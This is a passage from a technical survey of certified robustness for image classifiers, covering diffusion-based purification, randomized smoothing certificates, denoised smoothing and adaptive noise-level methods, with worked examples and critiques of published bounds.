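The larger problem is that the bound is the attack size plus a constant. Like a displacement bound, it can never certify a radius above R. It is smallest at t* = 0, when the purifier does nothing. Nie and colleagues use it to explain why t* should not be too large, and their first theorem to explain why it should not be too small. Their experiments fit this explanation, since accuracy under attack first rises and then falls as t* grows. But the second theorem cannot account for the rise, because the score mainly cancels the noise, while the triangle inequality adds their lengths.

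For a majority vote, q can be just under ½. On CIFAR-10 with t* = 0.1, the noise term alone is then about 13.5, so a classifier with R = 1.0 gets no certificate. The term falls below 1.0 only when t* is under about 0.0044, where the added noise has a standard deviation of about three brightness steps. Actual errors are far smaller than 13.5. Restormer's, for example, is 2.6 at a slightly higher noise level.

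The score term increases the bound further, and it assumes a maximum score length S that doesn't exist for the true score. When a noisy image lies far outside the normal range of pixel values, the true score points back toward that range, and its length grows with the distance, so no finite S covers every input. Even for ordinary noisy images, an accurate score at t* = 0.1 has a length of about 170, in units where pixel values run from −1 to 1. Taking that as the maximum would add another 9.7 to the bound, and the score gets longer as t approaches 0. The theorem is therefore compatible with any robust accuracy. The attack in *ADBM* (2024) later lowered DiffPure's reported robust accuracy from 71.29% to 45.83%.

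### The DiffSmooth theorems

*DiffSmooth* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) proves a similar bound for the reverse process alone, started from the received image after shrinking but without added noise. The proof assumes that the data density is twice continuously differentiable, that images have a finite mean squared length, and that the true score has length at most S/2. Because only the reverse process adds noise, C becomes √(d + 2√(d·ln(1/q)) + 2·ln(1/q)). This is smaller than DiffPure's constant by a factor of √2, not the factor of 2 stated in the paper. On CIFAR-10 at t* = 0.1, the noise term falls from 13.5 to 9.6.

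The theorem proves that recovered images lie within a distance of the original that can be computed if S is known. For realistic noise this distance is not small, although the paper concludes that recovered images lie in a small neighbourhood of the original with high probability. The data density affects the bound only through S.

Their other theorem covers one-step denoising, which subtracts all the predicted noise at once and is much faster than running the reverse process. The output should be close to the mean of the clean images that the exact reverse process would draw. The theorem bounds the distance to this mean by a constant times the network's loss at that input. But the loss is a squared error, so the bound should use its square root. For example, if only one clean image is possible and the noise prediction is off by 0.5, the output is off by 0.5σ, but the published bound is only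 0.25σ.

Being close to the mean also does not guarantee the right class. If the possible clean images belong to two classes, their mean can lie between the classes and resemble neither.

### Which inputs DensePure maps to the right class

Xiao, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *DENSEPURE*, ask instead which attacked inputs the reverse process returns to any image of the right class. They also start it from the shrunken input z without added noise. They assume the same smoothness of the data density p, a finite second moment, regular coefficients for the two processes and, for this result, an exact score. By Bayes' rule, the density of the purified image at a point x′ is then proportional to

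p(x′) · exp(−‖x′ − z‖² / (2σ²))

The purified image is therefore likely to be a common kind of image that lies near z.

For their main theorem they replace the random draw with the single point of highest density. An image x beats an image x′ of another class if its value in the formula above is larger. Taking logarithms turns this comparison into a linear inequality in z, so each x′ defines a half-space in which x wins. The intersection of these half-spaces is a convex region around x, and every input in it receives the class of x. Its boundary for a given x′ lies at a distance from x of

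D/2 + (σ²/D) · ln(p(x)/p(x′)), where D = ‖x − x′‖

The smallest such distance over all x′ of other classes is a valid radius at x. The proof compares densities instead of adding distances, so this radius can exceed the radius of f alone.

The distance also depends heavily on p. With D = 10 and σ = 0.5, it is 5 if both images are equally probable. It falls to 2.5 if x′ is e^100 times as probable, and to zero at e^200, so the purifier may change the class even without an attack. Such ratios are plausible for images, because a factor of 1.07 for each of 3,072 values gives a total ratio of about e^208.

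The full robust region is the union of the convex regions around every image with the right label, and it can be much larger than any one of them. An attacked image of a dog may be purified into an image of a different dog and still be classified correctly. Xiao and colleagues note that finding the largest ball around x inside this union is typically NP-hard.

The theorem does not cover DensePure's actual method, which draws samples from the reverse process and takes a vote. In high dimensions, the highest peak of a distribution may hold very little of the probability. Suppose two classes form Gaussian clusters in 100 dimensions, with standard deviations of 0.10 and 0.11 per value and centres 2 apart, and the narrower cluster holds 1% of the data. For an input halfway between them and σ = 0.5, the narrower cluster's peak is about 137 times as high, so the theorem's purifier returns a point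 in that cluster. Random draws land in the wider cluster more than 98% of the time. DensePure and DiffSmooth both take their reported certificates from randomized smoothing, not from these theorems.

### An example with two clusters

The majority-vote certificate can be computed when the data density is known. Suppose each image has 100 values and belongs to one of two classes. Each class is a Gaussian cluster with standard deviation s = 0.05 per value, and the two centres are 4 apart. Let x be the centre of one cluster, and let f have a certified radius of R = 1.0 at x. The purifier adds noise of size σ and runs the exact reverse process.

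The reverse process in effect picks a cluster and then draws an image from it. The probability of picking each cluster depends on its share of the data and on how close the noisy image is to its centre. Within the correct cluster, the formula that Nie and colleagues derive for a single Gaussian applies, and purification keeps only a fraction s²/(s² + σ²) of the attack, or about 4% when σ = 0.25. The remaining randomness moves the image by about 0.5, so if the process picks the correct cluster, the purified image almost certainly lies within 1.0 of x.

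If the clusters are equally large, the right one is chosen more than half the time as long as the attacked image is closer to its centre. The vote is therefore correct for every attack smaller than 2.0, twice f's own radius. If the class of x holds only a share w of the data, the radius falls by (s² + σ²)/4 · ln((1 − w)/w). With little noise, it is limited instead by how much of the attack remains:

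| Noise σ | Radius, equal clusters | Radius, class of x holds 1% of the data |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 1.12 | 1.12 |
| 0.05 | 1.80 | 1.80 |
| 0.25 | 2.00 | 1.93 |
| 1.0 | 2.00 | 0.85 |
| 2.0 | 2.00 | none |

At σ = 0.02, purification leaves 86% of the attack in place. At σ = 2.0, so little of the image remains that the purifier usually turns even an unattacked member of the rare class into one of the common class. When the clusters are equal, the vote is still right, but about a fifth of single purifications of a clean image go wrong, so the system needs more votes.

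The DiffPure bound certifies nothing here because its noise term at σ = 0.25 is 3.8, already well above R, and the norm of the true score is unbounded.

Purification in this example does not restore the original image. A typical member of a cluster lies 0.5 from the centre. After an attack of size 0.5, its purified version is in the right class but lies about 0.7 from the original, further away than the attacked image. *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* (2025) reports that real diffusion models also increased the l_p distance to the clean image. With the purifier's random draws held fixed, the models compressed the space of images, and stronger compression was associated with a larger gain in robustness. In the example, purifying two attacked images with the same noise also shrinks the distance between them, to about 4% of what it was if both stay in the same cluster.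 These measurements favour a certificate based on contraction around P(x) over one that requires a return to x, provided that someone can bound L.

### What a real image would require

The example assumes quantities that nobody can determine for a real image. Computing the DensePure radius requires the ratio p(x)/p(x′) for every image x′ of another class. A diffusion model can estimate densities, but an error of a few percent per pixel value compounds over thousands of values and can reduce the radius to zero.

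The proof also has to account for error in the learned score. Xiao and colleagues equate the divergence between the exact and learned purifiers' outputs with a weighted average of the squared score error. They first take this average over reverse paths from the attacked input, but then replace it with an average over noised clean images. A network that estimates the score accurately on noised clean images can still be wrong along those reverse paths.

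The correct average lets one calculate how accurate the learned score must be. If two distributions have KL divergence K, the probabilities they assign to any event differ by at most √(K/2). So if the exact process returns to f's certified ball with probability 0.9, the learned process does so with probability above 0.5 when K < 0.32. On CIFAR-10 at t* = 0.1, this allows a root-mean-square score error of about 2.4, or 1.4% of the score's typical length of 170. The training loss is not enough to confirm this accuracy, because it also includes noise that no network could predict, and the true score is unknown.

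Real purifiers also take finite steps. DiffPure uses a step size of 0.001, and Nie and colleagues found that a step size of 0.0001 barely changed its accuracy under attack. DensePure's main experiments use only ten steps. Neither paper bounds the error from finite steps, which would have to be added to the score error.

Purifying x + δ many times and classifying the results gives a reliable lower bound on the probability of the right class for that δ, whatever the density, the score or the step size. But an attacker can choose from infinitely many δ, so a certificate needs a proven limit on how much that probability can change between x and x + δ. Adding Gaussian noise to the input before purification provides such a limit.

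## Certifying the whole pipeline by adding Gaussian noise

Randomized smoothing adds Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ to every value of the input, runs the whole pipeline on many noisy copies, and returns the most frequent class. It needs neither the data density nor a bound on the purifier. An attack that changes x to x + δ shifts the centre of the noisy copies by ‖δ‖. If ‖δ‖ is small compared with σ, the noisy copies of x and x + δ have nearly the same distribution, so even an irregular pipeline must give each class a similar share of the vote in both cases.

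### The radius from a likelihood ratio

Let p_A be the probability that the pipeline gives the leading class on a noisy copy of x, and p_B the probability of the runner-up. Cohen and colleagues proved that the vote keeps its winner under every l2 perturbation smaller than

R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

The proof asks how likely a given noisy image z is as a copy of x + δ, compared with how likely it is as a copy of x. The ratio of the two densities is

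exp( δ·(z − x)/σ² − ‖δ‖²/(2σ²) )

This ratio depends only on how far z lies from x in the direction of δ, and it grows with that distance.

Let S be the set of noisy images that the pipeline assigns to the leading class. Noisy copies of x fall in S with probability p_A. The worst case for S is the set that has this same probability for copies of x but the smallest probability for copies of x + δ. We build it by adding points in increasing order of the ratio between the density of noisy copies of x + δ and that of noisy copies of x, stopping when the set has probability p_A for copies of x. The result is a half-space H whose boundary is perpendicular to δ and lies at distance σΦ⁻¹(p_A) from x.

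Any set S that is as probable as H for copies of x is at least as probable as H for copies of x + δ. For copies of x, the part of S outside H has the same probability as the part of H outside S. Every point outside H has a higher ratio than every point inside it, so for copies of x + δ, the part of S outside H is at least as probable as the part of H outside S. The two sets share the rest of their points, so S is at least as probable as H. This is the Neyman–Pearson lemma from statistics.

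For copies of x + δ, the boundary of H is closer by ‖δ‖, so the leading class has probability at least Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − ‖δ‖/σ). By the same argument, starting from the highest ratios, the runner-up has probability at most Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_B) + ‖δ‖/σ). The leading class wins as long as the first bound exceeds the second, and solving for ‖δ‖ gives R.

Certifiers usually replace p_B with its largest possible value, 1 − p_A, which simplifies the formula to R = σΦ⁻¹(p_A). With σ = 0.5 and p_A = 0.99, the radius is 1.16. The guaranteed share of the vote falls from 99% without an attack to 91% at an attack size of 0.5, 63% at 1.0 and 50% at 1.16.

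The simplified formula gives a much smaller radius when the remaining votes are spread over many classes. If p_A = 0.6 and no other class exceeds 0.01, the full formula gives 0.64 and the simplified one 0.13.

### Noise before the purifier

The proof requires only that the pipeline assign a class to each noisy image, possibly at random. If the system adds the noise before purifying and classifying, the composition f(P(·)) meets this requirement and the proof applies unchanged. The purifier is *post-processing*, a computation on noisy data without using the original data. No such computation can make the noisy copies of x and x + δ easier to tell apart.

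The certifier therefore needs no displacement bound ρ, Lipschitz constant L or recovery error η(ε), and it subtracts no distance from R. The purifier affects the certificate only through p_A, which the certifier estimates, so a bad purifier can make the radius small or prevent certification, but it can't make the certified radius false. This means the purifier can be a rounding step, which has no finite Lipschitz constant, or a diffusion model with a poorly trained score.

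*Denoised Smoothing* (Salman, Sun and colleagues, 2020) used this arrangement to certify pretrained classifiers, which usually fail on noisy images. The denoiser only has to remove the Gaussian noise, so its designers can train and test it on ordinary images with added noise, without anticipating any attack.

A pipeline with a random purifier can also purify each noisy copy several times and take a majority vote, since this inner vote is still post-processing. Suppose a single purification leads to the right class with probability 0.8 for every noisy copy. Then p_A = 0.8, and with σ = 0.5 the radius is 0.42. Taking the majority of five purifications per copy raises p_A to 0.94 and the radius to 0.79, but requires five times as much computation.

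DiffPure already has the required order, because it adds noise first and never uses the received image again. A majority vote over its runs is therefore a smoothed classifier, with σ = 0.17 at the CIFAR-10 setting t* = 0.1. If 99% of runs give the right class, the vote has a certified l2 radius of 0.40, whereas the distance theorem in the previous section gave none. At that rate, a single run is also guaranteed to give the right class at least 87% of the time after an attack of l2 size 0.2. The certified radius does not cover the l∞ attacks of size 8/255 in DiffPure's original evaluation, which can reach an l2 distance of 1.74.

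### Noise after the purifier

If the system purifies first and adds noise to P(x), the same formula gives a certificate around P(x). This certificate covers only changes to the purified image, so extending it to the raw input requires the distance bounds from earlier sections. If R = 1.16 at the purified point, the certified radius around the raw input is 1.16 − 2(0.3) = 0.56 for a purifier with ρ = 0.3, and 1.16/10 ≈ 0.12 for one with L = 10.

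In the rounding example from the first section, an attack of size 0.2 moved the purified image by 10, which is outside the certified radius of 1.16 around that image. But if the system adds the noise before rounding and the classifier labels 99% of the rounded copies correctly, the attack provably fails.

The same issue arises in ordinary image handling. If software crops and resizes a photograph before adding the noise, the certificate covers changes to the resized pixels. Extending the certificate to the original file would require a bound on how much resizing can enlarge a perturbation.

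### Estimating p_A from samples

Nobody can compute p_A exactly for a large network, so the certifier estimates it. The procedure of Cohen and colleagues has four steps:

1. Run the pipeline on a small batch of noisy copies, 100 in their experiments, and note the most frequent class.
2. Run it on n fresh copies, usually 100,000, and count how many receive that class.
3. Use the binomial distribution to turn this count into a lower bound on p_A that is too high with probability at most α.
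4. If the bound exceeds ½, return the class and the radius σΦ⁻¹(p_A), with the bound in place of p_A. Otherwise, abstain.

The second batch has to be fresh because the class that leads the first batch may owe some of its votes to luck.

Even a unanimous vote limits the radius. If the true probability were p, all n copies would agree with probability pⁿ. The smallest p for which this is at least α is α^(1/n), which is the lower bound after a unanimous vote. For n = 100,000 and α = 0.001, it is 0.99993, so no input can receive a radius above about 3.8σ. The following radii assume σ = 0.5 and α = 0.001:

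| Noisy copies n | Radius if 99% agree | Radius if all agree |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.67 | 0.75 |
| 1,000 | 0.99 | 1.23 |
| 10,000 | 1.11 | 1.60 |
| 100,000 | 1.15 | 1.91 |
| 1,000,000 | 1.16 | 2.17 |

When 99% of the noisy copies agree, using more than 10,000 copies barely increases the certified radius. When all of them agree, the radius is limited by the number of copies, not by the pipeline, and using ten times as many increases it by only about 0.3.

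Certifying a purified pipeline takes a lot of computation because both the purifier and the classifier f must run on every noisy copy of the input. Cohen and colleagues needed 110 seconds to certify each ImageNet image with a single ResNet-50 and no purifier. Prediction without a radius takes much less computation because it needs only enough copies to identify the most common class. At σ = 0.25, they could classify an ImageNet image with 100 copies in 0.15 seconds. Their system abstained on 12% of images with 100 copies, 4% with 1,000 and 1% with 10,000.

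### The limits for l∞ attacks

An l2 radius of 1.16 covers l∞ attacks up to 1.16/√d. That is about 5.3/255 on CIFAR-10 but only 0.8/255 on a 224 × 224 colour image, which is less than one brightness step.

A different noise distribution cannot improve this much. Kumar, Levine and colleagues (2020), in *Curse of Dimensionality on Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Robustness*, considered noise that is independent and identically distributed in each value, with variance σ². They proved that the largest l_p radius that follows from p_A and p_B is at most

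σ / (2√2 · d^(1/2 − 1/p)) · (1/√(1 − p_A) + 1/√p_B)

For p > 2, this bound shrinks as d grows. With σ = 0.5, p_A = 0.99 and p_B = 0.01, no noise of this kind can certify an l∞ radius above 16.3/255 on CIFAR-10 or 2.3/255 on a 224 × 224 image. Both limits are about three times the radii that Gaussian noise certifies.

The proof uses a classifier that sums all d values and compares the total with a threshold. The noise in the total has a standard deviation of only σ√d, because positive and negative errors partly cancel. An l∞ attacker who raises every value by t shifts the total by t·d, so a change of order σ/√d per value is enough to alter the vote.

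The bound assumes a fixed σ, but Cohen and colleagues point out that higher-resolution images remain recognisable under stronger noise. Averaging each 4 × 4 block of pixels turns a 224 × 224 image into a 56 × 56 one and divides the noise's standard deviation by four. A pipeline that begins with this averaging can therefore use four times the σ, which gives four times the l2 radius. But √d is also four times as large, so the l∞ radius is the same as for the small image.

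The l2 radius itself need not shrink as the input dimension d grows if σ is fixed. *Mitigating the Curse of Dimensionality for Certified Robustness via Dual Randomized Smoothing* (2024) cites an upper limit on this radius for any continuous noise that is symmetric about the origin. The limit is 5/√d times the radius of a ball that contains a fraction of about p_A of the noise distribution, and the paper describes it as shrinking with d. But for Gaussian noise that ball has a radius of about σ√d, so the limit is about 5σ at any resolution. It shrinks only if the length of the noise vector stays fixed while d grows.

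### Noise for l1 attacks

Since the l2 length of a perturbation never exceeds its l1 length, a Gaussian radius of 1.16 also holds for l1. Laplace noise, which earlier work used for l1 certificates, can do better. Its density falls off as exp(−|t|/b) in each value, so an attack changes the density of any noisy image by a factor of at most exp(‖δ‖₁/b). The total probability of the other classes, which starts at no more than 1 − p_A, can grow by at most the same factor. It stays below ½ while

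‖δ‖₁ < b · ln( 1/(2(1 − p_A)) )

With a standard deviation of 0.5 per value, b is 0.354, and p_A = 0.99 gives an l1 radius of 1.38.

Uniform noise between −b and b in each value also suits l1 but works very poorly for l2. Kumar and colleagues show that its certified l_p radius cannot exceed 2b/d^(1 − 1/p), whatever p_A is. This bound does not depend on d for l1, but for l2 on CIFAR-10, with the same standard deviation of 0.5, it is only 0.031. With any of these types of noise, the purifier can be applied afterwards as post-processing, although a denoiser trained on Gaussian noise may remove Laplace or uniform noise less well, which would lower p_A.

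### When the true radius is larger

The certificate is black-box tight because of the half-space H, the hypothetical worst case from the first section. But the worst case is a different half-space for each direction of δ, and a real pipeline may not resemble any of them.

Cohen and colleagues give an example in which the certified radius is far smaller than the true one. The noise has σ = 1, and a one-dimensional pipeline returns class B between −0.613 and 0.613 and class A everywhere else. At x = 0, class A has a probability of 0.54 under the noise, so the certified radius is 0.1. Moving x in either direction makes class B less likely, so the smoothed pipeline returns A at every x and the true radius is infinite.

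To certify a radius larger than R, the certifier needs information that rules out the half-space. *Double Sampling Randomized Smoothing* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) also measures the pipeline under a second noise distribution, typically a version of the first that contains only short noise vectors. If the pipeline makes almost no mistakes on short noise, its mistakes cannot fill a half-space, because a half-space contains short vectors too. The certificate is the largest radius that holds for every classifier consistent with both measurements.

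Their theory shows how large the gain could be. If the second distribution covered exactly the region where a two-class pipeline returns one class, the certificate would equal the true radius, but finding that region is as hard as the original problem. A weaker assumption is that the pipeline makes no mistakes on noise below a certain length. If the main noise also comes from a suitable distribution, the certified l2 radius is at least 0.02σ√d for sufficiently large d. At σ = 0.5, the formula gives 3.9 for a 224 × 224 image and 0.55 for CIFAR-10. The CIFAR-10 figure would not improve the certificate of an input that already has a radius of 1.16.

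Sampling can show that a pipeline rarely fails on short noise, but not that it never does. Using 100,000 samples, Li, Zhang and colleagues report larger radii than the standard certificate gives on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. The reproduction study *[Re] Double Sampling Randomized Smoothing* (2023) explains that the method can never be looser than the standard certificate because it uses more information. That holds for exact probabilities, but with a fixed number of runs, the second measurement leaves fewer samples for the first.

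Double sampling also makes purification harder. The theorem's noise varies in total length by at least 13% from copy to copy, compared with about 1% for Gaussian noise on CIFAR-10, so the denoiser must handle a range of noise levels. The certifier also has to run the same pipeline under both distributions, so if the denoiser takes the noise level as a setting, that setting must stay the same.

### A base model with a known Lipschitz constant

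A limit on how fast a model's output can change also rules out a half-space classifier, which jumps from one class to the other at its boundary. *Diffusion Models are Certifiably Robust Classifiers* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2024) proves such a limit for a diffusion classifier. This model, which has no separate purifier, adds noise to the image, measures how well a diffusion model restores the image given each class label in turn, and converts the errors into class probabilities. Because the errors are averages over Gaussian noise, the probabilities can change only gradually with the image.

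The resulting certificate is weak on its own because it assumes that the probabilities change at the maximum rate all the way from x to x + δ. Its l2 radius cannot exceed 0.39 and averaged 0.156. Chen and colleagues therefore adapted the classifier to noisy images and applied randomized smoothing. On CIFAR-10, this gave certified accuracies of 82.2% at a radius of 0.25, 70.7% at 0.5 and 54.5% at 0.75. These figures come from the standard formula, which does not use the Lipschitz constant.

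A certificate could in principle combine Gaussian smoothing with a Lipschitz bound on the pipeline. Suppose a two-class pipeline averages its probabilities over noisy copies instead of counting votes, and the probability has Lipschitz constant L. In the worst case, the probability then rises from 0 to 1 over a distance of 1/L instead of jumping. The maximum radius of 0.39 from the Lipschitz bound alone implies L = 1.28. With this L, σ = 0.5 and an average probability of 0.99, the certified radius would rise from 1.16 to 1.27. With L = 10, it would rise by only about 0.002. A useful gain therefore requires a model whose output changes little over a distance of σ, and the denoisers and classifiers in most pipelines have no bound that guarantees this.

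### Purifiers that read the input again

For the standard certificate to apply, the steps after the noise is added must not use the received image. Some diffusion purifiers compare the partly denoised image with the received one at every step to keep the two similar, so the certificate does not cover them. A purifier that has access to the received image could output it unchanged, including the attack.

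A certificate is still possible if the system adds fresh noise at every reading. Suppose the purifier receives two independent noisy copies of the same image, each with σ = 0.5. Their average has a noise level of 0.5/√2 = 0.354, and the density ratio for the pair depends only on this average. Two readings at 0.5 are therefore equivalent to one reading at 0.354. In general, the inverse variances add:

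1/σ² = 1/σ₁² + 1/σ₂² + … + 1/σ_k²

With σ = 0.5 and p_A = 0.99, the certified radius falls from 1.16 for one reading to 0.82 for two and 0.37 for ten. Keeping the radius at 1.16 with two readings requires noise of σ = 0.707 in each.

The rule also holds when a later reading depends on the results of earlier ones. It comes from Gaussian differential privacy, a theory of how much a noisy output can reveal about the data behind it. Each noisy reading has a ratio μ = ‖δ‖/σ, and the squares of these ratios add up over a sequence of readings. If a step uses only a fraction s of the received image, its μ is multiplied by s. A *privacy filter* extends the rule to noise levels that the system chooses as it goes, provided the sum of squares never exceeds a limit fixed in advance.

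*Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing* (Shpilevskiy, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) applies this accounting to a guided diffusion purifier. The purifier starts from pure noise. At each step, a pretrained diffusion model predicts a clean image from the current noisy one. The purifier moves this prediction part of the way toward the received image, blends the result with the current noisy image and adds fresh noise. The certificate relies on this fresh noise, which diffusion sampling adds anyway.

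The method keeps a running total for each pixel and stops the guidance before the total passes the limit. After that, it no longer uses the received image, so the remaining denoising is post-processing. The certified radius follows the usual formula, with the σ that corresponds to the limit.

Shpilevskiy and colleagues tested 250 ImageNet images. They report certified accuracy only at radius 0, which is the share of images that the system classifies correctly without abstaining:

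| Method | σ = 1.0 | σ = 1.5 | σ = 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One denoising step, no guidance | 62.0% | 38.4% | 26.8% |
| DensePure, 5 votes | 61.6% | 45.6% | 31.2% |
| Guided, 1 vote | 58.8% | 40.8% | 27.6% |
| Guided, 5 votes | 60.4% | 46.8% | 32.0% |
| Guided, then one denoising step | 61.2% | 44.8% | 31.2% |

Guidance with five votes did best at the two higher noise levels, but it beat DensePure with five votes by only three images at σ = 1.5 and two at σ = 2.0. At σ = 1.0, the simplest method was best. The results do not show whether guidance helps at any positive radius.

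The comparison at the higher noise levels also depends on which limit the experiments placed on each pixel's total. The proof requires 1/σ², but the printed algorithm uses 1/σ. The two agree at σ = 1.0. At σ = 1.5 and 2.0, the printed limit gives the purifier as much information about the image as a single reading at σ = 1.22 and 1.41, respectively. If the experiments used the printed limit, the guided method had an advantage at exactly the noise levels where it won, and radii from the usual formula would be too large.

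### Choosing the noise level for each input

A fixed σ works poorly for some inputs. A small σ preserves detail but limits the certified radius, while a large σ makes many images unrecognisable. Choosing σ separately for each image could address this, but the selection step would also read the raw input, so an attacker could try to change the choice. The standard certificate compares noisy copies of x and x + δ with the same σ, so it does not apply if the system picks 0.5 for one and 0.25 for the other.

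Sun, Mao and Vechev (2025), in *Dual Randomized Smoothing*, certify the choice as well. Suppose the system chooses the same σ for every input within R_σ of x, and the classifier with that σ has a certified radius of R_c at x. Within the smaller of the two distances, the system behaves exactly like one with a fixed σ, so its certified radius is

min(R_σ, R_c)

They obtain R_σ from a second smoothed classifier, whose classes are the allowed values of σ. It adds its own noise, fixed at σ_e = 1.0 for every input, denoises the result and takes a vote. If 80% of the votes are for σ = 0.5, then R_σ = 0.84. If the main classifier has R_c = 1.16, the final radius is still only 0.84.

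The two certificates can fail separately, so their error probabilities add. Splitting α = 0.001 equally between them reduces R_c only slightly, from 2.290 to 2.288 at σ = 1.0 with 99% of 100,000 votes.

Adding inverse variances would also cover this design, and it wouldn't require the choice of σ to be stable, but it would have to assume the smallest σ that the system might choose. With σ_e = 1.0 and a smallest σ of 0.25, the equivalent noise level is 0.24 even for inputs that receive σ = 1.0, a loss that certifying the choice avoids.

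The next table gives certified accuracies on CIFAR-10 in percent, using 10,000 samples per certificate. Every system uses a one-step diffusion denoiser. "Dual" chooses σ from 0.25, 0.5 and 1.0. "Multiscale" is the method from *Multi-scale Diffusion Denoised Smoothing*, which tries the largest σ first and moves to a smaller one if that σ cannot certify the input.

| Method | Radius 0 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1.25 | 1.75 | 2.5 |
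|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| σ = 0.25 | 86.61 | 57.02 | 35.30 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| σ = 0.5 | 73.49 | 49.46 | 38.20 | 19.54 | 0 | 0 |
| σ = 1.0 | 47.98 | 32.17 | 25.16 | 14.49 | 7.32 | 2.15 |
| Dual, same classifier | 68.34 | 41.28 | 29.01 | 12.73 | 4.73 | 1.83 |
| Multiscale, fine-tuned | 76.51 | 39.15 | 28.46 | 15.95 | 7.91 | 2.34 |
| Dual, fine-tuned | 70.53 | 45.27 | 34.15 | 17.84 | 8.83 | 3.14 |

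Sun and colleagues emphasise the dual system's relative gains over Multiscale, which are 15.6% at radius 0.5, 20.0% at 0.75 and 15.7% at 1.0. With the same classifier, however, a fixed σ = 0.5 beats the dual system at every radius in the table up to 1.25, and a fixed σ = 1.0 beats it from 1.25 upward. Fine-tuning lifts the dual system above all three fixed levels at 1.75 and 2.5, but the fixed systems had no fine-tuning. The dual system's advantage is that one model covers the whole range of radii, whereas σ = 0.5 certifies nothing beyond 1.6.

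The pattern is similar on ImageNet, where σ is chosen from 0.5 and 1.0. The fine-tuned dual system certifies 60.6% of images at radius 0.5, 48.0% at 1.0 and 33.6% at 1.5, compared with 55.8%, 41.0% and 30.8% for Multiscale. A fixed σ = 0.5 without fine-tuning reaches 64.4%, 52.4% and 34.8% at the same radii. At radius 2.0, the dual system certifies only 17.0%, compared with 25.2% for Multiscale and 24.0% for a fixed σ = 1.0.

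Having to certify the choice of σ probably explains much of the loss. The second classifier has to recognise the best σ under noise of 1.0, a level at which the main classifier gets fewer than half of CIFAR-10 images right. The second classifier's certified radius also limits the final one. Removing 1.0 from the allowed values of σ raised certified accuracy at radius 0.5 from 41.28% to 48.42% without fine-tuning, but no images could then be certified at radius 1.75 or beyond.

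The second vote raises the certification time on CIFAR-10 from 14.1 to 22.6 seconds per image. Training it takes more compute on ImageNet, where finding the best σ for each training image took 128 GPUs about 42 hours. However, once the choice of σ is certified, each σ can have its own purifier and classifier, because the proof doesn't require comparing the pipeline at different noise levels.

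## Certified accuracy measured with denoisers and diffusion models

Every system in this section adds Gaussian noise before purifying, so the certificate R = σΦ⁻¹(p_A) applies unchanged to all of them. A better denoiser, a better classifier or more computation can enlarge the radius R only by raising p_A, the probability that the system assigns the leading class to a noisy copy of the input.

Large radii require a very high p_A. A radius of σ requires p_A = 0.84, a radius of 2σ requires 0.977, and a radius of 3σ requires 0.99865. With 10,000 noisy copies and α = 0.001, an image can be certified at 3σ only if the pipeline misclassifies at most three copies. If a pipeline with σ = 0.5 has a certified accuracy of 38% at radius 1.5, it misclassified at most three of the 10,000 noisy copies of each image in that 38%.

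### From trained denoisers to diffusion models

Salman and colleagues found that a pretrained ResNet-50 had a certified accuracy of only 4% on ImageNet at radius 0.5 and 0% at radius 1.0. Placing a trained denoiser in front of the unchanged classifier raised these figures to 33% and 14%. A ResNet-50 trained on noisy images reached 52% and 39% without a denoiser.

"Denoised Smoothing: A Provable Defense for Pretrained Classifiers" compares two objectives for training denoisers, with a separate denoiser for each noise level σ. The usual objective minimises the squared distance between the denoised image and the clean one. The paper's alternative, the stability objective, trains the denoiser so that the classifier gives both images the same class. On CIFAR-10, the stability objective certified more images, because a denoiser can be accurate on average and still blur the details that the classifier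 needs.

The stability objective requires gradients from the classifier, which users of commercial image-recognition services don't have. Salman and colleagues therefore trained denoisers against substitute classifiers. Using substitutes reduced certified accuracy at radius 0.5 from 33% to 31% on ImageNet, but from 41% to 20% on CIFAR-10. They used the same approach to certify predictions from the Azure, Google, AWS and Clarifai services.

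*(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!* (Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues, 2022) replaced the specially trained denoisers with publicly available diffusion models. The only technical step is to find the diffusion time that matches σ. Smoothing produces x + σξ, where ξ is standard Gaussian noise. The forward process described earlier produces (x + σξ)/√(1 + σ²), where σ grows with time. The system therefore divides each noisy copy by √(1 + σ²) and gives the network the time at which the forward process reaches the same σ.

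Diffusion models usually represent pixel values on a scale from −1 to 1 instead of 0 to 1, which doubles all distances, so a σ of 0.25 becomes 0.5. On the linear noise schedule, σ = 0.25, 0.5 and 1.0 on the 0 to 1 scale correspond to times of 0.14, 0.26 and 0.40. The rescaling happens after the noise is added, so a poor match between σ and the time affects only p_A.

One diffusion model covers every σ, and its training on many noise levels also makes it a better denoiser at each one. Carlini and colleagues tested this by training several diffusion models on CIFAR-10 with different ranges of noise. They then measured how often an unchanged classifier recognised the denoised images:

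| Noise used in training | σ = 0.25 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the level being tested | 79.0% | 60.1% | 35.5% |
| All three levels | 81.6% | 68.1% | 43.0% |
| The full diffusion range | 85.5% | 72.3% | 44.8% |

### One denoising step or many

Carlini and colleagues use the one-step denoising described earlier and classify the result. The output is blurry because it approximates the mean of the possible clean images. The full reverse process produces sharper images, but at σ = 1.0 it often added details that changed what the image showed. Pretrained classifiers were more accurate on the blurry images than on the sharper ones.

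Carlini and colleagues attribute this to the fresh noise that each reverse step adds. The network has all the available information about x at the first step, and later steps can only lose some of it. The randomness also lowers p_A directly. Suppose a noisy photograph of a dog could have come from many clean images, 60% of which show dogs. The reverse process draws one of these images at random, so even a perfect classifier answers "dog" only 60% of the time. A one-step estimate is blurry but adds no randomness, so the classifier may recognise the dog every time.

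A further experiment supports the explanation based on randomness. Carlini and colleagues replaced the random reverse process with a deterministic one of 18 steps, which runs the network 35 times. At σ = 1.0 on CIFAR-10, a Wide-ResNet classifier then correctly classified 53.8% of denoised images, compared with 35.8% after one step. For a larger vision transformer (ViT), the figure rose only from 50.8% to 54.0%, perhaps because blur already affected it less. These are accuracies on single noisy copies, not certified accuracies, but they show that taking many steps does not in itself reduce accuracy.

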